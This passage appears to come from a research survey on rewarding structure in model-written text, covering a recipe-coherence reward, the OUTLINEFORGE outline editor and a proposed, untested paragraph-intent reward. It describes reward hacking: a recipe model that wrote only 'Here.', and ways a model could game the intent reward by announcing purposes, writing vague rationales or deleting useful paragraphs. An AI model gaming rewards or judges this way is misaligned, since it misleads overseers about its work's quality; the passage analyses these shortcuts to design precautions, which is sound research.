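Structure is harder to reward than grammar or clarity, but researchers have been trying to reward it since well before current language models. Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018) did so for recipes, where order matters, in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*. They trained a scoring program, the "teacher", on about 110,000 recipes. The teacher reads each recipe forwards and then with its sentences in reverse, and learns to represent the two versions as differently as possible. It ignores word order within sentences, so it can tell the versions apart only by sentence order.

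Let f(S) be the teacher's representation of a text S, a list of numbers, and let cos be the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. If S′ is the generated recipe, S the human one and S* the human one reversed, the reward is:

r = cos(f(S′), f(S)) − cos(f(S′), f(S*))

The recipe scores well if it resembles the proper order more than the reversed one. A second version of the reward makes the same comparison for runs of three to six sentences and gives each sentence its own score.

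When trained with the reward alone, the model learned to exploit the teacher. Asked for a chili grits recipe, it wrote only "Here." Bosselut and colleagues solved this by also continuing to train the model on ordinary recipes. They then compared how the steps in each generated recipe and in the human recipe would change the ingredients' temperature, shape and other properties. On one 100-point measure, the overlap was 51.9 without any reward for order, 47.9 with the reward for the whole recipe, and 58.3 with the reward for short runs.

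Rewarding local order thus helped, while rewarding the order of the whole text did harm, probably because a single score for the whole recipe doesn't identify which sentence was out of place. A report has the same problem on a larger scale, and it also lacks the human version that this reward needs for comparison.

*OUTLINEFORGE* (Bao, He and Yang, 2026) works on the outline instead of the finished text. It starts with an empty outline and builds it through edits such as adding, deleting and moving parts. A program carries out the purely structural edits, and a language model handles those that need new wording. To get training examples, the researchers take finished papers apart one step at a time, then reverse the steps to show how to build them. A complete paper usually takes 200 to 300 steps.

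Of the systems discussed here, this is the only one that can learn to move a section, so it comes closest to what a revision loop needs. The evidence for it is limited. Bao and colleagues describe rewards for coherence, scientific correctness and faithful citation, but their results table for literature surveys reports only precision, recall and F1. With GPT-4o-mini, F1 was 0.35 after 200 steps, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for two systems that write the outline in one go. They didn't compare the system with and without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell what the rewards contributed.

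### A possible reward for intents

Parts of these studies' methods could be combined to reward a model for labeling its paragraphs accurately or for fulfilling its intents, though none of the studies uses such a reward. The following is inference and has not been tested.

Suppose the model saves an intent zᵢ before writing each paragraph pᵢ, as in the experiments on stating intents. A separate labeler then reads the finished report without seeing the saved intents. Let q(zᵢ | pᵢ) be the probability it assigns to the type in zᵢ. Let eᵢ be 1 if a checker can quote a sentence that does what the rationale promises, and 0 otherwise. The intent reward is the average over n paragraphs:

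R_intent = (1/n) Σ eᵢ q(zᵢ | pᵢ)

As in R2-Write, a judge could also compare the whole report with a reference and give it a score Q of 1, 0.5 or 0. The total reward would be αQ + (1 − α)R_intent if Q is above 0, and 0 otherwise. To train revision as well as writing, the reward could depend on whether the revised report scores higher than the average of several unrevised ones, with a small penalty for changes that make no difference.

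This reward's weakness is that q measures how easy a paragraph is to label. The model can raise q by making the paragraph serve its purpose better, but also by opening with "This paragraph defines neap tides". It could also write a rationale that almost any sentence fulfills, such as "gives the reader relevant information", or avoid paragraphs that are hard to label. Suppose a report has eight paragraphs with one function each, which the labeler identifies with a probability of 0.9, and two that each define and compare, for which the probability is 0.6. If every rationale is fulfilled, R_intent is 0.84. Deleting the two mixed paragraphs raises it to 0.90, even if they were the most useful in the report.

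The model could also call nearly every paragraph "exposition". One way to discourage this is to reward log q(zᵢ | pᵢ) − log q(zᵢ), where q(zᵢ) is how often the labeler uses that type overall. But the highest rewards would then go to paragraphs that make a rare type very obvious.

This behavior is likely enough to plan for. The recipe writer, the document editor and the model with a bonus for refining all found such shortcuts, and even without training, models exploit a judge's weaknesses when they revise. Sadallah and colleagues also found that just telling models to plan their moves made their introductions more uniform. Rewarding recognizable moves would probably make the introductions even more uniform.

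Some precautions are fairly simple. Before the labeler reads the text, a program could delete sentences that only announce a paragraph's purpose. A list of needs, drawn up from the request before the model starts writing, would make it possible to penalize the model for deleting a useful paragraph or relying on a vague rationale.

A more basic limitation is that R_intent barely measures paragraph order. Shuffling a report's paragraphs would hardly change the reward, because most of them would keep their labels and still fulfill their rationales. Training on it could therefore produce clear, well-labeled paragraphs in a poor order. The reward could include a check that each technical term appears only after its definition, but a model could pass by avoiding technical terms. The safest course is probably to follow Parkar and colleagues, who left overall coherence out of the reward and had people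 judge it afterwards on reports the model did not see in training.
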